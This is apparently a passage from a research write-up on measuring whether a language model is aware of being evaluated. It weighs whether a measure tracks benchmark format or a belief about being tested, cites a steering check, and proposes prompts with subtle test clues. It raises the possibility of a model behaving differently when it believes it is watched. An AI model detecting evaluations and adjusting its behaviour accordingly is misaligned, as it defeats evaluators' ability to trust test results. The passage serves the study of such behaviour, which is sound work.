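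Some of the descriptions fit this reading. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as signs of awareness. Both phrases refer to benchmarks, but a model could recognize the style of a question without concluding that someone is testing it now. The two flagged programming sessions were about designing evaluations, so the measure picked up the topic of the text, much as a feature for "deception" might fire on an article about perjury.

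The result of the steering check is harder to explain by format alone, because the direction came from telling the model that it was being tested. Subtracting that direction lowered the measure on ordinary benchmark questions, which suggests that the model's state on those questions shares something with its state when it is told about a test. The shared part could still be the concept of a test rather than a belief that one is under way.

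New prompts could separate the two readings. One could be a student's real homework problem in exactly the format of a benchmark question, which would look artificial but not be a test of the model. Another could be a natural-looking request with one subtle clue that it is a test, such as a file path containing the name of an evaluation team. If the measure rose only for the homework, the state would be tracking format. If it rose only for the request with the clue, a belief about being tested would be the better explanation, and a researcher could then remove the clue and see whether the model behaves differently.
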